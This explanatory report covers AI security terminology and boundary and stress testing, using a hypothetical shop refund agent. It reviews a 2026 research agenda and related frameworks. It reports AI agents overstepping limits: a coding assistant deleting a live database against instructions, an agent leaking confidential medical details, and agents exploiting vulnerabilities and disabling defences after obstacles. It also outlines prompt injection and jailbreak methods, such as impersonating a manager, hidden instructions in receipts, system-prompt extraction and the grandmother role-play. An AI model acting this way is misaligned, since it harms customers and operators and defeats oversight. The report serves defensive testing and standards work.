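# Standard terms for AI security, and boundary and stress testing of AI systems

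## What are AI security, boundary testing and stress testing?

AI security is the work of protecting AI systems from attack and containing the harm they could do to other systems. Ten years ago it mostly meant research on inputs that fool image classifiers and other narrow programs. It now also covers the theft of models, the use of AI to break into computers, and the control of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by using tools and reacting to the results. Boundary testing and stress testing are two ways to find out how AI systems behave at their limits. A boundary test sends requests that fall on both sides of a line where the system's behaviour should change, or does change. A stress test runs the system under conditions harsher or stranger than normal use to find out how and when it fails.

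Specialists still use the field's main terms in different senses, and *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the field settle on a standard taxonomy. The terms and tests are easiest to follow with one example, an online shop's customer-service agent that answers complaints and pays refunds. The agent may refund up to £100 on an order by itself and has to pass anything larger to a member of staff.

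### What an AI system consists of

The shop's agent is built around a model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. A model alone can only produce text. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the software around the model as a loop. The software first combines the shop's instructions, the conversation so far, the refund policy, the order history and a list of available tools into one long input. The model generates an output from this input. The software interprets the output as an action, such as a call to the payment service for £40, and carries it out. The payment service's response goes into the next input, and the loop starts again.

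Permissions are the remaining part, and people often confuse them with instructions. An instruction ("never refund more than £100") is text that the model may fail to follow, whereas a permission is a limit that other software enforces, whatever the model produces. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. An account without the right to delete would have prevented the loss. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has a rule that developers and operators give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs for its function.

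### Why the same request gets different answers

The agent may do two different things when asked the same question twice. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws one token at random using those probabilities. The next step builds on that token. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of twenty tokens. Most of the differences are harmless changes in wording, but in an agent one early token can decide whether the output becomes a refund, a question to the customer or a call for a human.

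Operators can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, but the output can still vary. According to *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), a server that handles several requests together may add up the same numbers in a different order depending on the grouping, and small rounding differences can then change which token scores highest. An earlier study cited in the paper found that benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. Output can also vary for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a change in order records, a web service outage or a colleague's edit to the refund policy. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random draw does not stop a database from changing.

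A single run is weak evidence about a system. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* describes an experiment in which the evaluation company Vals AI gave six current models the job of recovering £350 for a cancelled train after the claims deadline had passed. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages within 15 simulated days, 50 of them to one MP's office, while Opus 5.5 sent eight in twelve simulated weeks. Such a wide gap is probably due at least partly to differences between the models. But Vals AI ran each model only once, so nobody can tell whether Grok usually sends 187 messages or 30.

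### Security and safety

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two terms by intent. It defines safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as withstanding deliberate attacks. The paper illustrates why this matters with a message sent over a noisy line. Accidental and deliberate damage to the message may be identical, but they require different remedies. A checksum, a short number that the sender computes from the message, will catch accidental damage. An attacker can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so the sender needs a secret key to protect against deliberate changes.

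Air Canada's chatbot had a safety failure when it told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. No such policy existed, and nobody had tampered with the chatbot. Stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, is a security failure without a safety failure, because the developer loses a valuable asset but the system still answers customers as before. Lin and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes over a self-driving car and crashes it, which is both a safety and a security failure.

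Real incidents do not always fit neatly into one category. In the train experiment, Anthropic's model Fable 5.1 read about the illness of the passenger's mother in a confidential email and disclosed it to five organisations. By the test of intent, this was a safety failure because there was no attacker, but most security departments would still consider a leak of medical information their responsibility.

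Many people use "safety" more widely. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), researchers in that field very commonly use it to mean roughly the prevention of harm from AI systems, and some definitions explicitly include misuse. This wider sense suits testing better, because a tester who sees money leave an account often cannot tell at first whether anybody intended it. It also fits the view in *Safety and security are not the same*, a post on the blog of the OECD, an intergovernmental body on economic policy. The writers, who speak for themselves and not for the OECD, hold that every security incident is a harmful event, but that many harmful events involve no attacker. Their example of an accident is a traffic camera that mistook the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate, after which officials fined an unrelated person. Their example of a security incident is an AI trading agent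 that transferred 55.5 units of the cryptocurrency ether, allegedly after someone fed it fraudulent prompts. The writers want extra information about security incidents, such as how easily others could repeat the attack and how many people already know of it, because those facts determine whether publishing the details would help defenders or equip more attackers.

Some writers also use "AI security" to mean the effects of AI on national security, such as its place in military and strategic competition between states. Gekker and colleagues note this usage but mostly keep to the cybersecurity meaning, and the UK government code treats AI security as a branch of cybersecurity. The two meanings overlap when a foreign state tries to steal a model. In other cases, the term can cause misunderstandings, since a budget for "AI security" might pay for protecting servers or for analysts who study a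 rival country's AI programme.

### Glossaries, taxonomies, standards and laws

Proposals to fix the vocabulary can take several forms, and these differ a good deal in force.

| Document | Contents | Example for the refund agent | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glossary | Terms with their definitions | "Refund: a payment that returns all or part of the price of an order" | Nobody, unless a contract, standard or law adopts its definitions |
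| Taxonomy | Ordered categories that show how concepts relate | Double payments come under "tool faults", forged receipts under "attacks" | Nobody, on the same condition |
| Technical standard | Requirements that an organisation can check itself against | The payment software shall enforce the refund limit | Organisations that adopt it, or that a contract or law obliges to follow it |
| Law | Duties, with consequences for a breach | The shop answers for false statements that its agent makes to customers | Everyone within its scope, with or without their consent |

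The British code combines these forms. Its glossary includes terms such as "data poisoning" (slipping malicious material into the data a model learns from). It also follows the convention of standards bodies, using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. But the code is voluntary, so its requirements bind only those who choose to follow it. The government wrote it as the basis for a global standard at ETSI, a European standards institute. Such a standard is also voluntary unless a customer writes it into a contract or a legislature refers to it in law.

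In law, however, Air Canada's own idea of what a chatbot is made no difference. The airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in February 2024 and ordered the company to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars.

### Testing the refund agent

The most familiar test of an AI system is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score the system. The shop might collect 200 typical complaints and find that the agent handles 90% of them correctly. This average is useful, but it doesn't show a lot of things, such as whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and calculate the share of successes, *p*. They score consistency on the task as (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 when the runs all succeed or all fail,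 and 0 when half of them succeed.

Two agents can both be right 90% of the time over ten tasks but differ in consistency. If one always passes nine tasks and always fails the tenth, its consistency is 1. If the other passes every task nine times out of ten, its consistency is 0.64. The shop can use the first agent by sending the tenth kind of complaint to staff, but the second may fail any customer. The average also doesn't distinguish a badly formatted reply from a refund of £10,000.

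A boundary test checks how a system behaves just either side of one limit. The tester asks for a refund of £100.00 and then for one of £100.01, keeping the customer, the order and the wording the same. The agent should pay the first and pass the second to a colleague. If it pays both, the shop's limit does not work. If it passes on both, customers wait for money that the agent could have paid at once. A benchmark of typical complaints, with refunds of £20 or £60, would reveal neither fault. The tester repeats each request many times because the agent's behaviour varies between runs, and should also check where the refusal comes from. If the payment service itself rejects £100.01, the shop loses nothing even when the model requests that refund, but if the limit exists only in the instructions, the model could ignore it on any run.

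For a stress test, the amount can be ordinary, say £40. The tester makes the payment service time out in the middle of the refund, so the agent has no information about whether the money went out. It may pay twice if it tries again without checking, and if it gives up and tells the customer that the refund is on its way, she may never receive it. A well-behaved agent would look up the payment first, and hand the case to a person if the lookup also failed.

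*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) applies tests of this kind to simulated customer support, online shopping with returns, and two other settings. Software sits between the agent and its tools and, with a set probability, replaces a tool's reply with a timeout or another fault. A program then checks the final state of the records, so an agent gets no credit for a polite message if the order is wrong. The study is small and its models are now old. In one set of runs, a simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and a more elaborate design, which reflects on its own failures, recovered from 35 of 52. These counts are too low to rank the designs with confidence. The method also omits the expensive case for a shop, in which a payment goes through but its confirmation is lost. In Gupta's procedure, a timeout returns an error instead of running the tool, so the payment has never happened and trying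 again is always safe. A tester of the refund agent would have to add the missing case.

In red teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and try to make the system misbehave, perhaps by claiming to be the shop's manager and announcing that today's limit is £1,000. Unlike an injected timeout, a red teamer has a purpose and changes approach after a failed attempt. The two methods can still overlap, since a dishonest customer who learned that timeouts produce double refunds would try to cause some. Red teaming also does not have to measure how often a failure would happen. One conversation in which the agent pays out £1,000 proves that the weakness exists, and the shop can then start repairing it.

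### Why the tests depend on the words

To report a failure rate, testers need a rule for what counts as a failure. Suppose that two testers examine the same 200 runs of the timeout test. In 6 runs the agent paid the refund twice. In 14 it paid once but told the customer that the refund had failed. In 10 it handed the case to staff, and in the remaining 170 it paid once and told the customer correctly that it had done so. The first tester counts only the runs in which the shop paid the wrong amount, and reports a failure rate of 3%. The second counts every run in which the agent did not settle the matter correctly by itself, and reports 15%. A manager who compared the two reports without reading the definitions would conclude that one agent failed five times as often as another, although both reports describe the same runs of the same agent.

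The same thing happens in published research. Red teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this rate depends on how successes are counted. An earlier study had sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta, taken one response to each, and reported a success rate of 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests, took 50 responses to each with the model's randomness set high, and counted a success if any of the 50 complied. They got 83%, without using any trick to get round the model's refusals. The two studies used different judges of compliance, and the high randomness will have contributed too, so the counting rule may not explain the whole difference. But the rule alone can have a large effect. A request that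 succeeds once in a hundred tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. One well-known study allowed its own method 392 responses per request and a rival method only one.

Readers can seldom correct such a comparison afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers do not state clearly how they computed their rates, and that recalculating a rate under another definition usually requires very detailed records of the original experiment. They had to rerun the experiments for their own case study because the existing records were not detailed enough.

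## What do experts recommend, and on what evidence?

AI security specialists have recommended both a shared vocabulary and harder tests, based mostly on their own judgement. Gekker and colleagues made the widest set of recommendations in July 2026, in an agenda of 18 priority areas. Seven of the twelve authors work at RAND, an American research institute, or at Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for developers and governments. One area is a standard taxonomy. Another is a framework for managing the risks of AI agents, and stress testing is a small part of it.

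### Who chose the priorities

The researchers interviewed five of the 30 senior specialists they invited: two from government, one from industry and two from nonprofit organisations. The interviews produced a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people, half of them from industry, then proposed more at a workshop. After the researchers merged duplicates, 68 projects remained. The participants rated the importance of each from 1 to 5, though they could leave some blank. Seven other experts, out of about 20 invited, estimated how much effort each project would take. Two researchers then searched public sources for existing work with the same aim, leaving out student projects and anything else too small to make much difference.

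Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that they found participants through professional networks and may have missed parts of the field. Participants voted on short descriptions, and the one for terminology covered only a better taxonomy of "AI security" and of its relation to trustworthiness, control and alignment. Individual specialists wrote the detailed proposals afterwards, largely from their own knowledge. The votes are therefore evidence of support for work on terminology in general, but participants did not vote on a glossary or on a particular stress test.

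### How the ratings became a ranking

The researchers didn't average the ratings as they stood. They first converted 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of the guide that participants had used for scoring. A single 5 therefore counts as much as ten 4s, and a 1 counts against a project. The average of the converted ratings is the project's importance. Cost-effectiveness follows from this formula:

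cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Effort is the experts' average estimate and covers organisational difficulty as well as money. The 1 stands for the new project. The researchers couldn't tell which of several similar projects would achieve most, so they gave each an equal share of the credit. For example, if three projects already exist, a fourth gets a quarter of the credit.

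Terminology scored 15.20 for importance and 0.51 for cost-effectiveness, so the importance score must have been divided by about 30. The tables do not list effort and existing work separately, so the 30 could come from, for example, an effort of 5 with five existing projects or an effort of 3 with nine.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Rank by score | Published rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
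| Hub for AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 | 1 | 1 |
| Assessment and auditing protocols | 36.83 | 1.74 | 2 | not listed |
| Specifications for red teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 | 3 | 2 |
| Incident response | 11.50 | 1.00 | 4 | 3 |
| Risk framework for AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 | 5 | 4 |
| Threat models of AI as an attacker | 29.13 | 0.65 | 6 | 5 |
| Incident reporting | 32.50 | 0.59 | 7 | 6 |
| AI security standards | 32.50 | 0.54 | 8 | 7 |
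| Analysis of effects on society | 13.18 | 0.53 | 9 | 8 |
| Standard taxonomy | 15.20 | 0.51 | 10 | 9 |
| Background checks for staff | 24.20 | 0.48 | 11 | 10 |

The agenda lists terminology ninth for cost-effectiveness, although it has the tenth-highest score, because the list leaves out assessment and auditing protocols, which scored higher. The agenda presents those protocols in its list of the most important areas instead and explains the change in an appendix.

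Equal shares are a questionable assumption, particularly for vocabulary. A second team looking for software flaws will probably find some that the first missed, but a tenth glossary may make agreement harder, because it gives people one more set of definitions to choose from. Under the formula, it would still count for a tenth of the benefit. The agenda's chapter on terminology advises new projects to build on existing ones to avoid adding to the confusion.

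### How firm is the rank?

The ranking of terminology depends on one person's vote. The calculation that shows this is plain arithmetic on the published figures and not a finding of the authors. Besides the average, the paper gives two standard deviations, which measure how widely the ratings are spread: 0.97 on the original scale and 28.62 on the converted one. Only one set of ratings fits all three numbers. Ten people rated the project, and they gave it one 5, five 4s, two 3s and two 2s:

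(1 × 100 + 5 × 10 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 0) ÷ 10 = 15.2

(The match requires that the authors divided by nine for the first deviation and by ten for the second, which are both common ways to calculate it.)

The one person who chose 5 contributed 100 of the 152 points. If that person had chosen 4, importance would have fallen to 6.2 and cost-effectiveness to about 0.21. Terminology would then have dropped out of the published list, since the project in eleventh place scored 0.48. The paper gives scores for only 20 of the 68 projects, so terminology's new rank is unknown. If instead one of the five people who chose 4 had chosen 5, cost-effectiveness would have risen to about 0.81 and terminology would have ranked sixth by score.

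The resource hub's first place is no more secure. Its figures are consistent with twelve raters, one of whom gave it a 5. If that rating had been a 4, the hub's cost-effectiveness would have fallen from 2.29 to about 0.33, and it would have dropped off the list. On the original scale, the hub averaged 2.75, compared with 3.5 for terminology. It came first because the experts thought it would be easy to do and the researchers found little existing work.

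The count of existing projects can also change the order. With either combination that gives a divisor of 30, adding one overlooked terminology project would push the score below 0.48. Gekker and colleagues accept that they may have undercounted, because they could search only for public work, and that their conversion may exaggerate extreme ratings. They argue that the count influenced the overall results less than importance or effort did. That may be true across 68 projects, but eighth and eleventh place are only 0.06 apart.

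A steep scale can make sense if a few projects really are ten times as valuable as the merely good ones, because an ordinary average would hide them. But it needs many raters, because the result depends on how many of them choose the top score. With ten or twelve raters, the list is best read as a set of projects that some informed people thought worthwhile, in no reliable order. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, the company's announcement of the agenda, concludes more broadly that the most cost-effective work is foundational, such as shared resources and assessment protocols. This is plausible, but the hub's first place adds little support for it.

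### The proposals for terminology

The argument for a taxonomy need not depend on the score. Gekker and colleagues give examples of terms that different communities use differently. "Alignment" may mean that a system follows its user's wishes or that it respects society's values. "Control" may mean the general problem of steering AI systems or a specific set of guardrails for a future system with general intelligence. Gekker and colleagues fear that funders, researchers and officials who misunderstand one another will miss chances to work together. They do not measure how much harm the confusion has done so far.

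Experts propose several projects to clarify the terms. One is a living glossary, similar to Wikipedia, with definitions, examples of use and common confusions. If a term has several meanings, the glossary would record all of them and explain who uses each one. Another project would survey researchers, officials and companies about how they use the terms now. Workshops would bring together people from machine-learning security, AI safety, alignment, trustworthy AI and AI ethics, and would have to publish where participants agreed and disagreed. Legal analysts would look for ambiguous terms in laws and bills, including the EU's AI Act, and suggest clarifications to legislative staff. Teaching materials would explain the main distinctions to policymakers and journalists.

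The sixth project would test whether the new definitions help by measuring how well different audiences understand them. This is the most useful of the six because the field has so little evidence on the question. Someone could give two groups of journalists the same account of the refund agent's failures, give only one group the glossary, and compare how consistently each group classifies the failures. This would show whether the glossary makes a difference before anyone asks a regulator to adopt it.

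Gekker and colleagues advise these projects to start with the most damaging confusions, and to separate misunderstandings from real disagreements, which a definition can't settle. They also warn against standardising while the field is still changing quickly.

Other chapters of the agenda also call for taxonomies, but differ on how much they matter. The chapter on sharing information about incidents treats an agreed classification as a prerequisite for nearly everything else, while the chapter on the resource hub treats a consistent taxonomy as helpful but optional, with simple tags being enough. Both positions make sense. An engineer looking for a tool to test a chatbot just needs to find it, and it hardly matters whether the hub files it under "safety" or "security". But two companies can't add up their incident counts unless they use the same categories. The chapter on incidents also favors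 extending existing catalogues, such as MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used list of attackers' methods, over creating parallel ones.

### The proposals for testing agents

The agenda's most direct call for stress tests is in its proposed risk framework for AI agents. Gekker and colleagues ask developers to build simulated environments and test agents in them before release, under conflicting goals, delayed feedback, hostile inputs and incomplete information. The framework scored 33.14 for importance and 0.84 for cost-effectiveness, both higher than the scores for terminology.

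All four can happen to the shop's refund agent. Its goals conflict if its instructions are to keep customers happy and to keep refunds low. Its feedback is delayed if the shop learns only weeks later that a customer lied. A forged receipt is a hostile input, and a missing order record leaves the agent with incomplete information. The tester can also combine these conditions, for example by sending a forged receipt for an order whose record is missing.

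Under the proposal, testers would examine the final result and also how an agent makes and revises its plans, which tools it chooses and what it changes along the way. A test that checked only the payment, for example, would pass an agent that paid the correct £40 after opening the records of a dozen unrelated customers.

An appendix to Gekker and colleagues' agenda calls for mechanisms that detect and limit unfamiliar behaviour, so that an agent works only in settings and on tasks that somebody has tested. If the shop has tried its agent only on refunds in pounds, the agent should hand over a claim in euros. The agenda doesn't ask for boundary testing by name, but this operating rule presupposes it, because an operator can't keep an agent within tested limits without knowing what they are. The framework also lists new abilities that should trigger a formal review, such as permission to change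 live systems or to create further agents.

These proposals are still an outline. They describe the framework's components as notional and give no number of runs, pass mark or definition of failure. Two laboratories could therefore follow the list and produce results that cannot be compared.

The chapter on assessment and auditing addresses part of this problem by recommending that researchers check whether assessments find real weaknesses, whether different assessors reach the same result, and whether organisations with good scores go on to have fewer incidents. Comparing assessors' results would expose a vague definition of failure.

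Another chapter covers AI agents that attack the computers they run on. It proposes benchmarks for how well an agent resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and for how likely it is to turn to hacking when its task becomes difficult. As evidence, the chapter cites Irregular's own experiments, in which agents with harmless tasks exploited vulnerabilities and switched off defences after running into obstacles.

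### Red teaming a company

In the agenda, Gekker and colleagues want specifications for red teams that attack an AI company to steal its model weights or research secrets, or to sabotage its most important computing work. This kind of red teaming has little to do with tricking a chatbot. They grade the attackers a team should imitate: OC3 is persistent criminals and other non-state groups, OC4 is some of the leading institutions with cyber capabilities, and OC5 is states with very large resources. They write that companies can already buy tests at OC3 and OC4, but that no commercial service can fully imitate a state.

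To come closer to simulating an attack by a state, a company would have to give its testers advantages that a state could obtain. These might include an employee's password, detailed knowledge of the systems, entry to the building, and the network access an attacker could gain through an undiscovered software flaw. The specification would also set the team's size, its budget and the length of the exercise. Without such requirements, a company could hire two people for a week, forbid them to use malicious code, and announce that it had passed. The paper suggests deadlines for repairs, for example two weeks for urgent weaknesses and four for serious ones, followed by a second test.

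If a specification names the level of attacker, readers can tell whether "we red-teamed our system" means that staff spent an afternoon typing offensive requests into a chat window or that a team spent months trying to break into a data centre.

### Commercial interests

The authors disclose that several of these recommendations could bring business to companies that some of them founded. Irregular sells red teaming, evaluations, security assessments and audits, and the authors say the proposals on red teaming, auditing, standards and public-private partnerships could enlarge its market. Two of them, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, co-founded Irregular and own shares in it, and its researchers helped design the study's methods, including the interviews and workshop. A third author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which develops tools to monitor agents and could gain from the proposals on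 risk frameworks, permissions and formal verification.

RAND sent the paper to independent reviewers who had no financial stake in the outcome, and gave them the full disclosure first. It asked them whether the methods could have favoured the interested parties and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. The paper lists these questions but doesn't give the reviewers' answers. Such a review can find a biased scoring rule or an exaggerated claim, but it can't correct for a panel of only ten people.

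Some of the recommendations go against the companies' interests. The authors write that red teaming by governments, which can draw on secret intelligence, may be better than commercial red teaming. They also suggest that auditors should rotate and should not advise the companies they audit, which would restrict Irregular and its competitors. Neither company's disclosure mentions terminology, so the request for common terms is less open to suspicion of self-interest than the request for tests, though it had weaker support in the vote.

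### What other experts recommend

Two months before the agenda appeared, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) called for common terms in a narrower area, how outside testers can examine an AI company's most advanced models without exposing its secrets. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They drew on three workshops held between October and December 2025 and on consultations with 39 experts in all. Google, whose models such a framework would cover, supported the project.

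Developers who sign a European code of practice promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but the code doesn't define sufficient access. A developer might consider an ordinary user account enough, while an evaluator might expect to see the model's weights. Hurel and colleagues recommend that everybody adopt a common scale of access, and offer one with three levels. At the first, testers can only send requests and read the replies. The second gives them some information about the inside of the model, such as the probabilities it assigns to tokens, and may let them train it further. At the third, they can examine everything, including the weights and the training data.

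The level of access affects what a test can find. A tester at the first level has to repeat a request many times to estimate how often the refund agent would refuse it. A tester who sees the token probabilities can learn some of this from a single run. An evaluation report that states its level of access therefore helps readers judge how far to trust a test that found no problems.

Hurel and colleagues also rate the risks of each kind of access, and consider the ability to alter a model's internals the most dangerous. They rate accidental exposure as a high risk for evaluation data, and note that attackers could use test results to learn which weaknesses and defences are already known. This makes it harder to safely share the detailed records that other teams may need to compare tests. Evaluators will probably have to share some of those records only with people they have vetted.

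The two groups give different advice on timing, but their advice concerns different sorts of term. Hurel and colleagues want early coordination between the European code, British frameworks and other international commitments, so that "adequate access" does not come to mean something different in each jurisdiction. Gekker and colleagues caution against fixing terms too soon. A definition of access levels can be settled now and revised later, because anyone can check whether a tester has seen the weights. People who disagree about "alignment" often disagree about what AI systems should do, and a standard can't resolve that. Hurel and colleagues call a common vocabulary "necessary but not sufficient", and also ask for agreed practices for granting, monitoring and withdrawing access.

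*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study produced with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, offers a partial check on the demand for tests. It surveyed 53 specialists about 105 areas of technical research. According to IAPS's *Expert Survey* page, each specialist rated only some of the areas, on importance and on tractability, meaning how readily research could make progress. The areas rated most promising were mainly about early warning and monitoring. They included tests of specific capabilities, such as cyberattacks, deception and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, along with better oversight of agents and research into how abilities emerge as models grow.

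This supports measurement more than it supports stress testing. A capability test shows what a system can do at its best, and an agent that appears harmless in such a test could still fail when a tool times out. The survey is weak evidence for or against standard terms, because it covered technical research and a glossary doesn't obviously count as that. Its title does show how terms vary. *Expert Survey* has the subtitle "AI Reliability & Security Research Priorities" in the think tank's version, while the version on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, refers to "AI Safety & Security". Both versions describe 53 experts and 105 areas.

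All three groups want better ways to examine advanced AI systems, and both the agenda and the survey give special attention to agents. The agenda and RUSI both call for common terms, but their agreement is worth somewhat less than that of two groups with no members in common. Omer Nevo, a senior author of the agenda, also took part in RUSI's taskforce, and RUSI's paper names Irregular as one of the field's evaluators. Only RUSI recommends the scale of access levels. Only Gekker and colleagues propose a general glossary of AI security, surveys of how people use its terms, comprehension tests, and stress tests of agents under the four named conditions.

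## What makes a security definition usable?

A definition is usable if people who have never met can apply it to the same case and reach the same answer. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has rules for writing definitions that help prevent many common mistakes. But readers can still interpret a carefully written definition differently, so someone has to test it on real cases. A term that appears in test results also needs a rule for counting instances of it.

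### How to write a definition

ISO's *Terminology work* (2022) recommends defining a concept by naming the next broader class and then the features that distinguish the concept from others in that class. For example, an optical mouse is a computer mouse that detects movement with light sensors. The reader learns from "computer mouse" that this is a hand-operated pointing device, and the light sensors distinguish it from a mechanical mouse, which has rollers and a ball.

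The previous edition, ISO's *Terminology work* (2009), describes how definitions can fail. Two definitions are circular if each relies on the other. If "virgin forest" is defined as a forest that consists of a natural tree stand, and "natural tree stand" as a tree stand that grows in a virgin forest, a reader who knows neither term learns nothing. A definition can also be too broad and include things that don't belong, or too narrow and exclude things that do. One check is to replace the term with its definition in a sentence and see whether the meaning changes.

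It is easy to break these rules with "prompt injection". "The injection of malicious prompts into an AI system" is circular. "An attack that makes an AI system misbehave" is too broad, because it would include stealing an employee's password and raising the shop's refund limit. "An attack that hides commands in a web page" is too narrow, because the commands could just as well be in an email. A better version would be:

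*prompt injection: attack on an AI system that uses text in the model's input to try to override instructions from the system's operator or a legitimate user*

The broader class here is "attack on an AI system". The rest gives the means and the target.

A drafting template from oneM2M, a body that writes standards for connected devices, adds that a definition must not contain a requirement. A £100 limit on refunds, for example, belongs in the shop's policy, not its glossary. If the glossary defined a refund as "a payment of up to £100 that returns all or part of the price of an order", an agent that wrongly paid out £1,000 would not have made a refund, and a test that counted faulty refunds would miss the overpayment.

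ISO's *Terminological entries in standards* (2011) calls for one term per concept and one concept per term within a field, but acknowledges that actual usage is often messier. A standard can list a synonym as "admitted", or as "deprecated" if its writers want to discourage its use. An AI security glossary could deprecate "jailbreak" as a synonym for prompt injection while still listing it for readers who come across the old usage.

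### Fault, error and failure

Definitions are more useful as a set. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives separate meanings to three words that people often use interchangeably. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. The definitions are not circular, because "fault" depends on "error", "error" on "failure", and "failure" on what the system is supposed to do.

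A vulnerability is a fault inside the system that lets an outside fault do harm, and an attack is an outside fault that somebody causes maliciously.

Suppose the shop has written its £100 limit only in the agent's instructions. This is a vulnerability, and it stays dormant as long as customers ask for £40. Then a customer poses as the manager to get £1,000, which is an attack. The model accepts the claim and generates a payment request for £1,000, so the system now contains an error. The service has failed when the money leaves the account.

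If the payment service also enforced the limit, the model would still have failed, but the system as a whole would not have. A tester who reports a "failure rate" therefore has to say which components the system includes.

This vocabulary took a long time to develop. A joint committee of two professional bodies began work on it in 1980, and its members presented seven position papers in 1982 and a synthesis in 1985. A book followed in 1992, with a glossary in five languages, and security was added to the list of attributes only then. The 2004 paper was the result of another nine years of revision. AI security researchers can borrow much of this work, but the history suggests that they will need more than a few workshops to produce a full vocabulary.

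It also has a limitation that matters more for AI than for older software. Nobody can identify a failure without knowing what correct service is. The refund limit is clear, but "a helpful answer to an upset customer" is not. Avižienis and colleagues recognise that a system can follow its specification and still fail because the specification did not properly describe the system's purpose. Someone then has to make a judgement. Avižienis and colleagues also wrote that the field had not yet agreed on how to measure dependability and security.

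### Prompt injection and jailbreak

People confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking because both usually involve sending a model cleverly worded text. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", 2026), a survey of prompt injection, defines a jailbreak by its goal, which is to make a model produce content it was trained to refuse. It defines prompt injection by how it works. An application combines its own instructions with outside text, and the outside text overrides the instructions because the model does not reliably separate the two.

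| | Prompt injection | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker tries to override | Instructions from the operator or a legitimate user | Refusals that the developer trained into the model |
| Usual attacker | A user, or an outsider whose text the agent reads | The user |
| Route | The conversation, or a document, email or web page | Usually the conversation |
| Success | The system does what the attacker wants, against its instructions | The model produces what its training should have made it refuse |

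*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) calls an injection direct if the attacker types it as a user, and indirect if the attacker puts it in material that the agent later retrieves. A customer who poses as the manager is trying a direct injection. The sentence "approve this claim in full" hidden in a forged receipt is an indirect one.

The definition of an attack should not include its success. Otherwise every prompt injection would succeed by definition, and the attack success rate would always be 100%. ISO's substitution check shows a similar problem in everyday usage. If a jailbreak is an attempt, then "we achieved three jailbreaks in 100 tries" becomes "we achieved three attempts in 100 tries", which is not what the writer meant. The sentence should say "three successful jailbreaks".

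Three cases are harder to classify.

If a customer persuades a shop's agent to reveal its confidential instructions, *SoK* counts this as prompt injection because the attack breaks only the application's rules. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) lists it as one of the two standard kinds of direct injection. A useful test, suggested by *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), is whether the request could be acceptable in another context. An agent might properly reveal a pricing algorithm during an internal audit, but it should never help with a biological weapon, so only the weapon request is a jailbreak.

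*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) instead uses "prompt injection" for getting the attacker's instructions into the model's input, and "jailbreaking" for the next step, in which the model does something that its training or the application's instructions forbid. By these definitions, the customer who obtained the confidential instructions did both. Two competent teams using different definitions could therefore study the same leak and disagree about whether it involved a jailbreak.

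In another case, somebody asks a model to play a late grandmother who used to recite dangerous recipes. This is a jailbreak but not an injection if the model has no operator instructions to override. The same message would be both if sent to the shop's agent, whose instructions restrict it to refunds. The right label therefore depends on the system's setup as well as the attacker's words.

The last case is a receipt with a hidden instruction for the agent to write forbidden content. This is a jailbreak delivered through indirect injection. A tester should record both labels, since the totals would otherwise depend on which one the tester thought of first.

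The distinction affects what a shop should test. The *Framework* paper points out that an agent can resist jailbreaks and still be vulnerable to direct injection. Paying out £1,000 is ordinary for a shop, so training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to prevent it.

### From a definition to a measurement

A tester can know exactly what a prompt injection is and still not know how to count one. ISO's 2009 edition keeps the two matters apart. It treats what it calls "operational definitions", which explain how something works or how people apply it, as supplementary information and not as proper definitions. A glossary entry can therefore stay short, provided that each test report states its own counting rules. For the refund agent they might look like this:

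| Choice | Example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of attack | One new conversation of up to ten customer messages | A tester who counted messages could report a rate ten times lower |
| Number of attempts | 100 conversations for each of 20 test orders | More attempts give more chances of at least one success |
| Success rule | The payment record shows more than £100 without staff approval | A tester who read only the conversation might count promises that the agent never carried out |
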